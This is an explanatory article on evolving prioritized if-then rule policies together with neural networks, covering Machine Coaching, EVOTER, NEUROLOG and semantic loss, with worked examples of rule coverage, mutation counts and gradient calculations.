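# Evolving rule-based policies together with neural networks

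## Rules, networks and evolutionary search: the background

In machine learning, a policy is a mapping from what a system perceives to what it decides. A person can write a policy as a list of if-then rules, or a computer can learn one and store it as numbers in a neural network. Rules are easier to read, but networks are easier to train and cope far better with raw input such as images. One family of methods tries to combine these strengths by using an evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to look for a good set of rules while a neural network learns alongside it. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) describes a system that starts with an empty rule list and random network weights, then improves both together until they come close to a hidden set of rules.

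### One controller, written twice

Take a controller for an electric heater in a hallway. It has three yes-or-no facts to go on: whether the hall is cold, whether a window is open, and whether there is frost outside. The owner might write:

1. If the hall is cold, turn the heater on.
2. If the hall is cold and a window is open, turn the heater off.
3. If the hall is cold, a window is open and there is frost outside, turn the heater on.

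Later rules take priority over earlier ones. Rule 2 is an exception to rule 1, since the heat would escape outdoors, and rule 3 is an exception to rule 2, since pipes can freeze. Anyone in the house can read the rules and remove rule 3 if they disagree with it.

A single artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, can produce the same behaviour. Its inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. It multiplies "cold" by 3, "window open" by −2 and "frost" by 2, adds the results, and switches the heater on if the total exceeds 2.5. The neuron gives the same result as the rules whenever the hall is cold, and keeps the heater off otherwise. But a reader can't recognise the exception about frozen pipes in the numbers 3, −2, 2 and 2.5 (30, −20, 20 and 25 would work just as well), and has to try all eight combinations of inputs to find out what they do.

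*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) trains a small network on medical records. Its hidden layers have 32 and 16 units, so there are 512 weights between those two layers alone. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) points out that such a network's behaviour comes from the interaction of a very large number of weights, so inspecting them one at a time explains little. Rule sets can also become hard to follow. One that *EVOTER* evolved for preventing heart failure had 46 rules and a default, and many of the rules were redundant.

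### Atoms, literals and contexts

Thoma and colleagues use a few terms from logic. An atom is a yes-or-no concept, such as "cold" or "window open". A literal is an atom stated as true or as false, so "window open" and "not window open" are two literals of one atom. The context is the set of literals that hold for one input, such as "cold, not window open, not frost". A rule has a body, which lists the literals it requires, and a head, which is the literal it concludes. Rule 2 is written "cold, window open implies not heat".

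A rule applies when the context contains every literal in its body, and the highest-priority rule that applies determines the decision. If no rule applies, the system abstains. The heater rules abstain whenever the hall is warm, because all three require "cold". The neuron still outputs an answer for a warm hall, and the owner can't tell from that answer that nobody considered the case.

### Why gradient descent cannot train a rule as it stands

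Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers lie from the right ones. The gradient then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

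Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes efficiently, working from the output layer back to the input. The whole procedure assumes that the loss is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope at each point. The slope must also be nonzero most of the time for learning to make progress.

Rules break both conditions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives the example of a decision tree, a branching set of if-then tests, for bank credit. The tree refuses anyone who already has a loan or has a balance below 10,354.5, and approves the remaining applicants if they are older than 26.5. Raising the balance threshold by one unit changes no decisions unless a customer's balance lies in the gap, so the loss stays the same and the slope is zero. When the threshold is raised far enough to pass a customer's balance, that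 decision flips, the loss jumps, and the slope is undefined at the jump. A gradient step therefore leaves the threshold where it was, however bad it is.

Choosing which concepts appear in a rule is even harder, because there is no halfway point between "frost" and "window open" to step through. Suppose the body of rule 3 is the product cold × window × frost, with each factor 0 or 1. The slope with respect to "frost" is cold × window, which is zero unless both of those conditions hold. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023) analyzes the corresponding derivatives for a network built from logical operations and finds that, in most cases, they carry little useful information at discrete points.

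A programmer can restore the gradient by replacing the hard step with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that each input goes partly down both branches of the tree, but the result is no longer a set of crisp rules. Marton instead uses the straight-through operator, which computes the decision with the hard step and the gradient with the smooth curve. This keeps the final tree crisp, but the gradients do not exactly match the function that makes the decisions.

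Gradient methods can learn discrete rules, but they need a smooth substitute for the rules, and someone has to devise one for each rule language. Thoma and colleagues call their hidden policies non-differentiable, which is true of the rules as written. But a decision tree could make the same decisions, and Marton's method trains such trees with gradients. The case for evolution is that it needs no substitute, whatever form the rules take.

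### Search by variation and selection

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly makes altered copies of its current candidates (variation), gives each copy a score called its fitness (evaluation), and keeps some of the better ones as parents of the next round (selection). Variation can be mutation, which randomly changes one candidate, or crossover, which combines parts of two.

Suppose the heater's owner has recorded what the heater should have done on 100 cold evenings. The window was shut on 70 of them, open without frost on 25, and open with frost on 5. A candidate with only rule 1 gets 75 evenings right. One mutated copy adds rule 2 and gets 95, while another adds "cold implies not heat" and gets 25. Selection keeps the copy with 95, and a later mutation that adds rule 3 brings it to 100. Selection uses only the number of right answers, so the algorithm doesn't need a slope.

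A drawback of evolutionary search is that it must test each change to determine whether it helps. Shahrzad and colleagues note that adding or removing even one clause can have a large effect on performance, and suggest this is probably why their rule sets took more generations than evolved networks to reach the same level. Marton lists heavy computation among the main drawbacks of evolving decision trees. When each candidate also contains a neural network, as in the system of Thoma and colleagues, the network needs a round of training before the candidate can be scored.

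A search that tries many candidates will also find some that score well by luck. To guard against this, researchers divide the labelled data into three parts. They train the network on the training set, choose between candidates using the validation set, and take the final measurement on the test set. Choosing the best of a hundred candidates by their validation scores slightly inflates the winner's score, so the test set has to stay out of both training and selection. Thoma and colleagues used 20,000 examples for training and 2,000 each for validation and testing.

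### Four jobs for a network

A neural network can help an evolving rule set in four different ways, and the choice among them determines whether the finished policy still contains a network.

A neural network can recognise the concepts that the rules mention. In the experiments of Thoma and colleagues, each input is a row of eight images of handwritten digits, where a 1 stands for a true atom and a 2 for a false one. The network converts the images into literals, and the rules convert the literals into a decision. The network stays in the finished system, so a decision can be wrong even if a person can read every rule. This happens if the network misreads a 2 as a 1 and the rules are then applied correctly to the wrong literals.

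It can also act as a teacher. Kodavanti and colleagues first train a network on a medical dataset, then evolve rule sets to imitate it. A rule set's fitness is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network:

fitness = (number of inputs where rules and network agree) / (number of inputs)

This score does not directly use the original diagnoses. Once the search ends, the rules work without the network, and a doctor could apply them by hand.

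Some decisions are too dangerous or too expensive to try out. A hospital, for example, would not test half-evolved prescribing rules on patients. A neural network can instead serve as a predictor, learning from past records of contexts, actions and outcomes to estimate how well a new decision would turn out. *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (2020) describes this as a loop. The best candidates act in the real task, their results train the predictor, evolution continues using the predictor's estimates, and the cycle repeats. Other models can also serve as the predictor; for heart failure, Shahrzad and colleagues used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Whatever the model, a search that maximises an estimate will also find cases where the estimate is too high, so the predictor's errors can end up in the rules.

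The remaining step is to propose mutations. Thoma and colleagues generate new rules at random, so most attempts are wasted. A network that has learned what plausible rules look like can propose better ones, and some recent systems use a language model for this.

### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" causes some confusion because two research communities use it differently. Thoma and colleagues use it for a body of logical knowledge, which they note other authors call a theory, a program or a knowledge base. Their policies make one yes-or-no decision per input. Each input is unrelated to the previous one, and each wrong answer lowers the score by one mark.

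In control and in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), a policy repeatedly chooses an action, and each action changes what comes next. *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management* (2024) defines a decision policy as D(C) = A, a function from a context to the actions to take in it, and notes that the policy can be either a neural network or a set of rules. A standard test is cart-pole, where a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. Shahrzad and colleagues evolved a policy for it that pushes left if 0.11 × (cart velocity)³ is less than 0.87 × (pole angle), and right otherwise. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) presents an eleven-clause program for swinging up a two-link pendulum, derived from a neural teacher.

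These rules look much like the heater rules, but they have to be scored differently. A push that looks poor now may keep the pole from falling two seconds later, so nobody can mark a single push as right or wrong, and the score has to come from the whole run. Small errors can also build up, because each one leaves the system in a slightly worse position for the next decision. Success on single yes-or-no decisions is therefore weak evidence of success at control, and vice versa.

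### Ancestry

*A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) traces the idea of evolving rules to John Holland, who proposed such systems in 1976 and built the first one, CS-1, with Judith Reitman in 1978. Its rules matched strings of 0s and 1s, with "#" as a wildcard, so the condition 1#1 covered both 111 and 101. CS-1 learned to find its way through a maze with seven locations. Holland's later, fuller design was hard to get working, and interest waned until 1995, when Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, which judged a rule by how accurately it predicted the consequences of its action. In these systems, individual rules compete, and the whole population makes decisions together. In a parallel line of work, which Bull dates to Smith's work of 1980, entire rule sets compete, and the 2026 framework resembles this line more closely.

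Researchers began using neural networks in classifier systems early. *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) describes a 2002 system by Larry Bull and Toby O'Hara that put a small neural network inside every rule, which made the rules more flexible but probably much harder to read. Work on classifier systems continues, for instance in *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026), which is about rules that also predict the effects of an action.

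The other line of research behind this work is neural-symbolic research, which combines neural networks with logic. In *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017) describe a typical cycle in which existing knowledge is translated into a network, which is trained on examples and used for reasoning before readable rules are extracted from it. Someone has to supply the initial knowledge. This is also true of NEUROLOG, the 2021 system on which Thoma and colleagues build, although it accepts rules of any form. Logic Tensor Networks (2016) and ∂ILP (2018) instead made the logic differentiable, so that gradients could pass through it.

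Researchers still use this differentiable approach. *XLOG* (2026) searches for rules and learns perception in one differentiable system, but a rule it learned for detecting meetings scored zero when the data were split more strictly to prevent leakage from duplicates.

Some earlier systems learned rules that were neither hand-written nor differentiable. MetaAbd (2021) learns logic programs and perception together, and NSIL (2022) alternates between training a network and running a symbolic rule learner. Thoma and colleagues cite both, and claim only that most earlier methods assume a predefined structure, a rule template or some background knowledge. Their own system still has a fixed list of atoms and a fixed rule format, but it starts with no rules.

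## How the rules are written and mutated

When a rule set is built from scratch through random changes, its format must allow new rules to be added without disrupting the old ones. Thoma and two colleagues use the format of Machine Coaching, which one of them, Loizos Michael, designed for people who correct a machine by explaining where it went wrong.

### Correcting a policy by adding to it

*Machine Coaching* (Michael, 2019) gives the example of an assistant that handles phone calls. It starts with six rules. One forbids interrupting the user during a meeting at work, and another forbids it between midnight and 6 a.m. Another turns off the ringer if a call comes in when the assistant may not interrupt. But the user wants calls from their spouse to ring regardless.

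An ordinary learning program would have to work this out from the user's behaviour. After the user has accepted several silenced calls from the spouse's number, the program might rewrite the ringer rule to exclude that number. Michael objects that rules changed this way soon become unreadable, and that the program may change the wrong one. For example, if the user was overseas and the spouse happened to call only between midnight and 6 a.m., dropping the night-time rule would fit the evidence just as well.

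In Machine Coaching, the user asks why the phone didn't ring, and the assistant lists the rules that led to its decision. The user replies that it may interrupt when the spouse calls. The assistant adds one rule, "if there is a call from the spouse's number, may interrupt", gives it priority over the two rules it contradicts, and leaves the six original rules unchanged. Users can fill gaps in the same way. When the phone rings too loudly on a weekend work trip, the user explains that being abroad on a work trip counts as being at work, and the assistant adds that as a rule.

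Priorities make the format suitable for evolution because a mutation can append any rule to the end of the list and the policy will still give at most one answer per context. Thoma and colleagues extend NEUROLOG, which used the logic programming language Prolog, but they considered Prolog programs too hard to modify by mutation.

### What happens when rules disagree

In the full version of Machine Coaching, rules can form chains, where one rule's conclusion is a condition of the next. Michael therefore defines decisions in terms of arguments. An argument for a conclusion is a minimal set of facts and rules that leads to it. One argument attacks another if it concludes the opposite of something the other relies on, unless the rule under attack has higher priority. Observed facts also attack arguments that contradict them, and no rule can override a fact.

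To reach a decision, the machine accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeats until nothing changes. The number of arguments can grow exponentially with the number of rules. Michael proves that the machine can avoid listing them all by tracking only the surviving rules, which takes time polynomial in the size of the rule set and the context.

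Thoma and colleagues need only a small part of this. Every rule has the conclusion h or not h, where h is the decision, so no rule feeds into another and every argument consists of a single rule. They also put the rules in one fixed order, and the last rule that applies determines the decision.

The format also separates "false" from "unknown", so the system does not assume that an atom is false when a context doesn't mention it. With eight atoms that can each be true, false or unknown, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible contexts. The experiments use only the 2⁸ = 256 in which every atom has a known value.

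### A five-rule policy, context by context

Thoma and colleagues illustrate their system with a target policy of five rules over the atoms p1 to p8. The table shows how many of the 256 full contexts each rule applies to, and how many it decides because no higher-priority rule applies.

| Rule, from lowest to highest priority | Applies in | Decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. not p1, not p2, not p3 implies h | 32 | 12 |
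| 2. not p1, not p2, not p3, p4 implies not h | 16 | 12 |
| 3. not p5, not p6 implies not h | 64 | 32 |
| 4. not p5, not p6, p7 implies h | 32 | 16 |
| 5. not p5, not p6, p7, p8 implies not h | 16 | 16 |
| No rule applies (abstention) | | 168 |

Counting is easiest from the bottom of the list. Each literal in a body halves the number of matching contexts, so rule 5, with four literals, applies in 256 / 2⁴ = 16 contexts. No rule overrides it, so it decides all 16. Rule 4 applies in 32 contexts, but rule 5 overrides it in the 16 where p8 is true. Rule 3 applies in 64 contexts and decides the 32 where p7 is false.

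In the other 192 contexts, at least one of p5 and p6 is true. In an eighth of these (24), p1, p2 and p3 are all false, and p4 splits them equally between rules 1 and 2. In total, the policy concludes h in 28 contexts (12 + 16) and not h in 60 (12 + 32 + 16), and abstains in the remaining 168.

Without priorities, each rule would have to include its own exceptions. Rule 1 would need the condition "not p4" and would also have to require p5 or p6, which takes two rules because a body can't contain an "or". Doing this throughout turns five rules with 16 literals into seven rules with 31. With priorities, however, nobody can tell what a rule does without reading the rules after it. Rule 1 appears to cover 32 contexts but decides only 12. The order also matters, because moving rules 1 and 2 to the end of the list would change the decision in four contexts.

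Thoma and colleagues exclude from their datasets every context in which the target abstains. For this target, that leaves 88 contexts. The datasets contain no examples from the other 168, so the evolved policy is not penalized for answering in them. It can therefore match the target on every labelled example without abstaining where the target does.

### Clone, add, simplify

Each generation has a single parent, and every offspring starts with a copy of its rules. Three kinds of symbolic mutation are possible.

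- **Clone.** The offspring keeps the parent's rules unchanged.
- **Addition.** The algorithm draws a random context and creates two offspring. One gains the rule "this context implies h", and the other gains "this context implies not h".
- **Simplification.** The algorithm takes the newest rule, removes one literal from its body and adds the shortened version to the end of the list. It creates one such offspring for each literal.

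A rule made by addition has all eight literals in its body, so it applies to exactly one of the 256 contexts. An example is:

not p1, p2, not p3, p4, not p5, not p6, not p7, p8 implies not h

Simplification might drop p8, so that the rule covers two contexts. Each further removal doubles that number, so a rule with m literals covers 2^(8−m) contexts. After six removals in total, the example could become "not p5, not p6 implies not h", which is rule 3 of the target and covers 64 contexts.

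Additions alone could reproduce any policy over eight atoms, but they would need a separate rule for each labelled context. For this target that would be 88 rules, little better than a lookup table. Simplification is the only mutation that generalises from one context to others.

It also works only on the newest rule, so once the algorithm has added another rule, the earlier ones can never become more general. No mutation adds a literal to a rule, so the only way to correct a rule that is too broad is to add a later exception, which again starts from a single context.

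Suppose evolution has found rule 3 but not the two rules after it. The policy is then wrong in the 16 contexts where p5 and p6 are false, p7 is true and p8 is false. A random context has a 1 in 16 chance of being one of them, so the chance of drawing at least one in five draws is 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28%. This helps to explain why Thoma and colleagues, who settled on five additions per generation, found that making several shortened the search considerably.

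Most added rules are still wasted. With this target, about two thirds of random contexts fall where the target abstains, so no labelled example can test the new rule. In the remaining third, one rule of each pair has the wrong conclusion. So only about one new rule in six is correct on a labelled context from the start, assuming the network reads the images correctly.

### Two options for the network

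Each offspring also needs a neural network, which Thoma and colleagues provide through one of two "neural mutations". The offspring either inherits the parent's weights or starts from random ones. Inheritance preserves what the parent's network has learned about the images, including any misreadings, while a random start discards all of it.

The algorithm combines both neural mutations with every symbolic one. If it draws a contexts for addition and the newest rule has m literals, the number of offspring is:

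2 × (1 + 2a + m)

The 1 is the clone, 2a is the number of added rules, which come in pairs, and m is the number of simplifications. The factor of 2 comes from the two neural mutations. With a = 5 and a newest rule of eight literals, this gives 2 × (1 + 10 + 8) = 38 offspring. The first generation has only 22, because an empty policy has no rule to simplify. The total falls again as the newest rule gets shorter, to 26 when it has two literals. These figures assume that each of the five additions produces a pair, as the general description of the algorithm specifies. If each produced only one offspring, the maximum would be 28.

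In a system that has only rules, a clone makes exactly the same decisions as its parent, so selection always has at least one candidate that is no worse than the parent. Thoma and colleagues note that this guarantee no longer holds once networks are added. A clone then goes through another round of training, or starts again with random weights, and may end up worse than its parent.

### Why dead rules pile up

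Simplification keeps the old rule in the list and adds the shorter version after it, with higher priority. The new rule's body contains only literals from the old body, so the new rule applies whenever the old one does. The old rule is then a dead rule, meaning it can never determine a decision again.

Dead rules stay dead and accumulate, because none of the three mutations deletes or reorders rules. In the five-rule target, for example, rule 3 has two literals, so writing it exactly takes one addition and six simplifications, which leave behind six dead rules. The other four rules take 6, 5, 6 and 5 steps. Even if selection picked the right offspring in every generation, the finished policy would contain 29 rules, 24 of them dead.

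A real run could take a different route, since other rule sets make the same decisions. For example, it could replace rules 4 and 5 with the single rule "not p5, not p6, p7, not p8 implies h". But any rule that evolution has generalised will still have its earlier versions above it in the list, which makes the policy harder to read.

The published algorithm does not remove these leftovers, though doing so would be easy. For each rule, a program could check whether any later rule has a body made up entirely of literals from the earlier one. If so, it could delete the earlier rule without changing any decision. This check misses rules that several later rules cover together, but with only eight atoms, a program could find those too by running all 256 contexts and noting which rules never decide one. Neither check requires any training, whereas a deletion mutation would create extra offspring,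 each with a network to train.

Michael's original learner does remove rules. In the procedure he analyses, the machine shows a coach the rules behind its prediction, and deletes a rule if the coach doesn't recognise it or finds that it contributes nothing. If the coach points out a missing rule or a counterargument that the machine can't answer, the machine adds the relevant rules with higher priority than the ones they contradict.

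Michael proves a guarantee for this procedure, in the style of Leslie Valiant's theory of probably approximately correct learning. The user picks two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine ends up with a rule set that the coach would object to in at most a fraction ε of new contexts. The time this takes grows polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the coach's own rules can be put in a single order.

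That result depends on a coach who already has the target rules and can identify the one that is missing or wrong, so it doesn't carry over to the evolutionary version. The evolutionary algorithm has only labels and must find which rule to add by trial and error, checking whether each addition improves the score.

### A trial with rules alone

Two of the three researchers who developed the neural version had tested the evolutionary mechanism without a network four years earlier, with another colleague. *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches* (Markos, Thoma and Michael, 2022) examines how well coaching works. It uses algorithms as coaches because few people are fluent in formal logic, nobody can look inside a human coach's head to see the target policy, and people get tired.

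Markos and colleagues generated 132 target policies over 20 atoms. Many consisted of stacks, in which increasingly specific exceptions follow a general rule, as in rules 3 to 5 above. For each target, they sampled 1,000 contexts and discarded those on which the target abstained. They gave the coach 70% of the rest as labelled examples and kept 30% for evaluation. The coach could give advice in a further 500 unlabelled contexts. The 2026 experiments used the same policy generator.

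The study compared four coaches, two of which first trained a decision tree on the labelled examples. Whenever the learner disagreed with the tree, the coach turned part of the tree into a new rule. Suppose the learner predicts "output" because of the rule "a implies output", while the tree predicts "not output" after testing a, b and c. The first coach passes on the full path through the tree, "a, not b, not c implies not output". The second passes on the shortest part of the path that is more specific than the learner's rule and still leads to the tree's answer, in this case "a, not b implies not output".

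The third coach used a random forest of 20 trees, each trained on a tenth of the examples, and chose the most specific path that matched the forest's output. The fourth, the evolutionary coach, used almost the same mutations as the later system, except that it considered one context per generation and added a rule only if the rule would change the learner's decision in that context.

| Coach | Correct on the coach's examples | Correct on evaluation set | Final rule set compared with target |
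|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, full path | 96% | 93% | smaller |
| Decision tree, shortest part | 96% | 93% | smaller |
| Random forest | 85% | 84% | larger |
| Evolutionary | 94% | 80% | larger |

These are averages over all the targets. The evolutionary coach did worst on new contexts, with 19% of its decisions wrong and 1% abstentions. It also took the most computing time, because it had to test every mutation against all the labelled examples. Its rules overfitted those examples. It did nearly as well on them as the tree coaches, but lost 14 percentage points on new ones, while the tree coaches lost three.

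The starting point of each rule probably explains much of this. With 20 atoms there are 2²⁰ (just over a million) contexts, and a freshly added rule covers one of them. The coach had at most 700 labelled examples, so the new rule almost certainly matched none. A rule with m literals matches a share 1/2^m of random contexts, so it would have to shrink to about nine literals before it could be expected to match even one example. Until a rule matched an example, the algorithm had no useful score to guide which literals it removed. After that, one correct answer was enough to count as an improvement, whether or not the rule accurately described the target. Markos and colleagues likewise attribute the length of the evolutionary coach's rules to starting from complete contexts.

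The 2026 experiments avoid this problem by using only eight atoms, with 2,000 validation examples. For the five-rule target, each of the 88 labelled contexts appears about 23 times in the validation set, so even a rule that covers a single context has a measurable effect. A better score in these experiments would therefore not show that the search itself had improved. It is also unclear how well the method would work with 20 atoms and a network to train. Thoma and colleagues leave larger targets to future work.

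A decision tree coach can supply better rules than evolution, but it needs contexts to learn from. In the 2022 study, the coach could see the value of every atom. In the later system, those values are hidden in images, and the network can't read them reliably until it has been trained, which itself requires rules. A tree therefore has no contexts to learn from at the outset. Evolution can still start because it only needs to compare final decisions. The case for evolving rules is weaker later in a run, when the network reads the digits well and its output could serve as training data for a tree.

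### A richer language for rules

EVOTER, the system of Shahrzad and colleagues, evolves rules in a less restricted format that uses numbers directly. A condition compares a measurement with a constant or another measurement, and can multiply either by a coefficient or raise it to a power. It can also use measurements from earlier time steps. For example, a rule for a patient might require the current blood pressure to be more than 1.2 times the reading from three steps ago. In the system of Thoma and colleagues, that comparison would already have to be an atom, and a network would have to learn to recognise it.

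EVOTER's decision procedure differs too. Every rule set ends with a default rule, which acts when no other rule applies, so the system never abstains. Shahrzad and colleagues report that evolution often finds the most common action first, makes it the default, and then adds rules for the exceptions. For the five-rule target above, the default "not h" alone would be right in 60 of the 88 labelled contexts. But as with the heater neuron, the answer doesn't show when nobody had considered the case.

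If several rules apply, EVOTER can execute the first, choose between them by the coefficients attached to their actions, or execute all of them, depending on the task. Kodavanti and colleagues use a version for medical classification in which the rules cast weighted votes. If one rule proposes "disease" with a weight of 0.6 and two others propose "healthy" with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, "healthy" wins by 0.9 to 0.6, even though the rule with the largest weight proposes "disease". To explain the result, a reader has to add up the weights of all the applicable rules, whereas in a prioritised list one rule is enough.

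EVOTER also has a wider range of mutations. It can change a threshold, a comparison sign or a time lag within a condition. It can add, replace or remove conditions within a rule, and change the rule's action. It can also add or delete whole rules, shuffle their order or pick a new default. These mutations give the search ways to undo its mistakes that the three used by Thoma and colleagues do not.

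The system rejects some mutations before testing them. If a rule already requires an age above 65, the system rejects an added condition that the age is below 50, since no patient could satisfy both. It also rejects conditions that add nothing, such as "not Hispanic" in a rule that already requires "Asian" in the same field. The evolutionary algorithm of Thoma and colleagues needs this check less because its rules start as consistent contexts and only lose literals, so they can't become contradictory.

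EVOTER keeps a population of rule sets and can combine two parents, which is impossible when only one organism survives each generation. It chooses at random between three forms of crossover:

- **Single-point crossover** takes the first part of one parent's list and the last part of the other's.
- **Uniform crossover** goes through the lists position by position and picks the rule from either parent at random. If one list is longer, its remaining rules go in as well.
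- **Combine-rules crossover** copies one parent, picks a rule from the other, and adds that rule's conditions to the rules in the copy that have the same action.

The last of these makes rules more specific, the reverse of simplification. An overly broad rule can thus become narrower without a separate exception.

Crossover is riskier for prioritised rules than for rules that vote. In a prioritised list, a rule's effect depends on the rules above it, and swapping in half a list from another parent can add rules that override it or remove the ones that handled its exceptions. Voting rules also affect one another's results, but each keeps its weight regardless of its position in the list.

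EVOTER also has steps to keep its rule sets short. It counts how often each rule's conditions are met, and leaves out rules with a count of zero during crossover. It then removes conditions that are always true or always false, and one of any two logically equivalent rules. These steps would not remove the dead rules described above. A dead rule's conditions are still met in some contexts, so its count is above zero, even though a later rule always makes the decision. It also covers fewer contexts than that later rule, so the two aren't logically equivalent. EVOTER would lose a dead rule only by chance, through mutation or crossover.

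## How rules without gradients can train a network

Before the algorithm can score an offspring, it has to train the offspring's neural network. The training data give only the final decision for each row of images, h or not h, without labeling each image as a 1 or a 2. The network can therefore learn about the digits only through the rules, which have no useful gradient.

Thoma and colleagues get around this with a method from NEUROLOG. Tsamoura and Michael (2020) first described the system in *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, and Tsamoura, Hospedales and Michael (2021) published it under the same title. NEUROLOG works backwards from each label to all the contexts that would have produced it, then trains the network to make those contexts more probable.

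### A network, a translator and a rule module

NEUROLOG has three parts. The neural network takes in the images and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each atom, used as the probability that the atom is true. The translator turns these numbers into a context, for example by converting 0.8 for a1 to "a1" and 0.3 for a2 to "not a2". The rule module applies the rules to that context and returns a decision.

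The rule module must support deduction, which goes from a context to a decision, and abduction, which goes from a decision back to every context that leads to it. Tsamoura and Michael require nothing else of the module, so a programmer can write the rules in any logical language, or even as ordinary program code. One of their tests uses a variant of chess, with a black king and two white pieces on a three-by-three board. The network receives nine images, one per square, and the label specifies only whether the king is safe, stalemated or mated. For the label "mated", abduction lists every permitted arrangement of the three pieces that mates the king.

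Thoma and colleagues keep this design and give the rule module a third operation, induction, which adds a rule to the policy. The evolutionary algorithm uses induction for its mutations.

### One training step

For each training example, the program:

1. runs the network on the images to get a probability for each atom;
2. abduces every context that leads to the example's label;
3. joins these contexts with "or" into one formula, the abductive feedback;
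4. computes the probability that the formula is true, given the network's outputs;
5. takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss;
6. adjusts the network's weights by backpropagation.

The probability in step 4 is the weighted model count. If the network's output for an atom is q, the positive literal has probability q and the negative literal 1 − q. A context's weight is the product of the probabilities of its literals, and the weighted model count is the sum of the weights of all the contexts in the formula. The loss in step 5 is the semantic loss:

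loss = −ln(total weight of the contexts that lead to the label)

It is zero when the network is certain of a context that gives the right decision, and it grows without limit as the total weight approaches zero.

Take a policy with two rules, the second having higher priority:

1. a1 implies h
2. a1, a2 implies not h

Suppose the network outputs q1 = 0.8 for a1 and q2 = 0.3 for a2.

| a1 | a2 | Decision | Weight |
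|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | h | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| true | true | not h | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| false | true or false | abstain | 0.20 |

If the label is h, the loss is −ln 0.56 = 0.58. The weight is q1 × (1 − q2), so the slope of the loss is −1/q1 = −1.25 with respect to q1 and 1/(1 − q2) = 1.43 with respect to q2. Gradient descent moves against the slope, which raises q1 and lowers q2. If it could change q1 and q2 directly, a step with a learning rate of 0.05 would take q1 to 0.86 and q2 to 0.23, raising the probability of h from 0.56 to 0.67. In practice, backpropagation uses these slopes to calculate the slopes for the network's weights.

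If the label is not h, the weight is q1 × q2 = 0.24 and the loss is 1.43. The slopes are −1.25 for q1 and −1/0.3 = −3.33 for q2, so training pushes both outputs up, q2 more strongly. The stronger push belongs on q2 because the translator would convert these outputs to "a1, not a2", for which the rules give h, and the decision becomes correct only if a2 changes.

### Where the slope comes from

In this calculation, the rules only determine which contexts go into the sum. Once those contexts are known, the loss is the logarithm of a sum of products of the network's outputs, and it has a gradient wherever the sum is above zero. The program never needs to calculate how the decision would change if a rule changed slightly. This also means that the rules stay fixed while the network learns, and only a mutation can change them.

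In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) derived semantic loss from a list of requirements. For example, making a formula stricter must never lower the loss, and two logically equivalent formulas must give the same loss. They proved that semantic loss is the only function that meets all of them, apart from multiplication by a constant.

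The experiments with semantic loss used a fixed formula that applied to every example. In one, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing, and the formula required its output to be an unbroken path between those points. Adding semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share that were entirely correct from 6% to 29%. NEUROLOG instead builds a separate formula for each label.

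### When the policy is missing a rule

A policy has few rules at the start of evolution, which limits what the network can learn from it. The table shows what happens to the example if evolution has not yet found the second rule.

| Policy | Label | Total weight | Loss | Slope for q1 | Slope for q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | h | 0.56 | 0.58 | −1.25 | 1.43 |
| Both rules | not h | 0.24 | 1.43 | −1.25 | −3.33 |
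| First rule only | h | 0.80 | 0.22 | −1.25 | 0 |
| First rule only | not h | 0 | infinite | undefined | undefined |

With only the first rule, the contexts "a1, a2" and "a1, not a2" both lead to h. Their weights add up to 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.80 whatever the value of q2, so the network still gets feedback about a1 but none about a2.

No context leads to not h, so that label has no explanation. Tsamoura and Michael mention that a label may have none, but their training algorithm has no separate step for this case. Thoma and colleagues do not describe one either, though they leave the first organism untrained because its policy is empty. A program could skip such examples or cap the loss at a large constant. Either way, the examples would contribute nothing to the gradient.

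This is probably better than lowering q1 to push the network away from h. If the full policy produced the labels, a1 is true in every example labelled not h, so lowering q1 would train the network to get a1 wrong.

Early in a run, many examples have no explanation. In the five-rule target from the previous section, only 28 of the 88 labelled contexts have the label h. An organism whose only rule concludes h therefore gets feedback from about a third of its training examples.

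Some of that feedback is also wrong. A rule made by addition contains all eight literals, so at first h has just one explanation, and every example labelled h pushes the network towards the same eight readings. Suppose the rule is:

not p1, not p2, not p3, not p4, p5, not p6, p7, not p8 implies h

The target also gives h in this context, but only 1 in 28 of the examples labelled h matches the context fully. The others match it in part. Across all 28 contexts, 152 of the 224 individual readings (68%) agree with the rule.

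The same network processes each image separately, so its output can't depend on the image's position. With this rule, it would receive "true" as feedback for 39% of the images of a 1 and 18% of the images of a 2. It could learn to distinguish the two digits from this feedback, but if its outputs settled at exactly these frequencies, both would be below 0.5, and the translator would label every image false. Lopsided feedback like this can leave a run stuck. Thoma and colleagues tried adding a training signal that doesn't depend on the rules, but it made no measurable difference.

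### Using every explanation

Only one of the explanations for a label matches the actual images, and the program has no record of which one. ABL, an earlier system that also trains networks by abduction, uses a single explanation per example. It hides some of the network's predictions and fills in values that fit the rules and the label.

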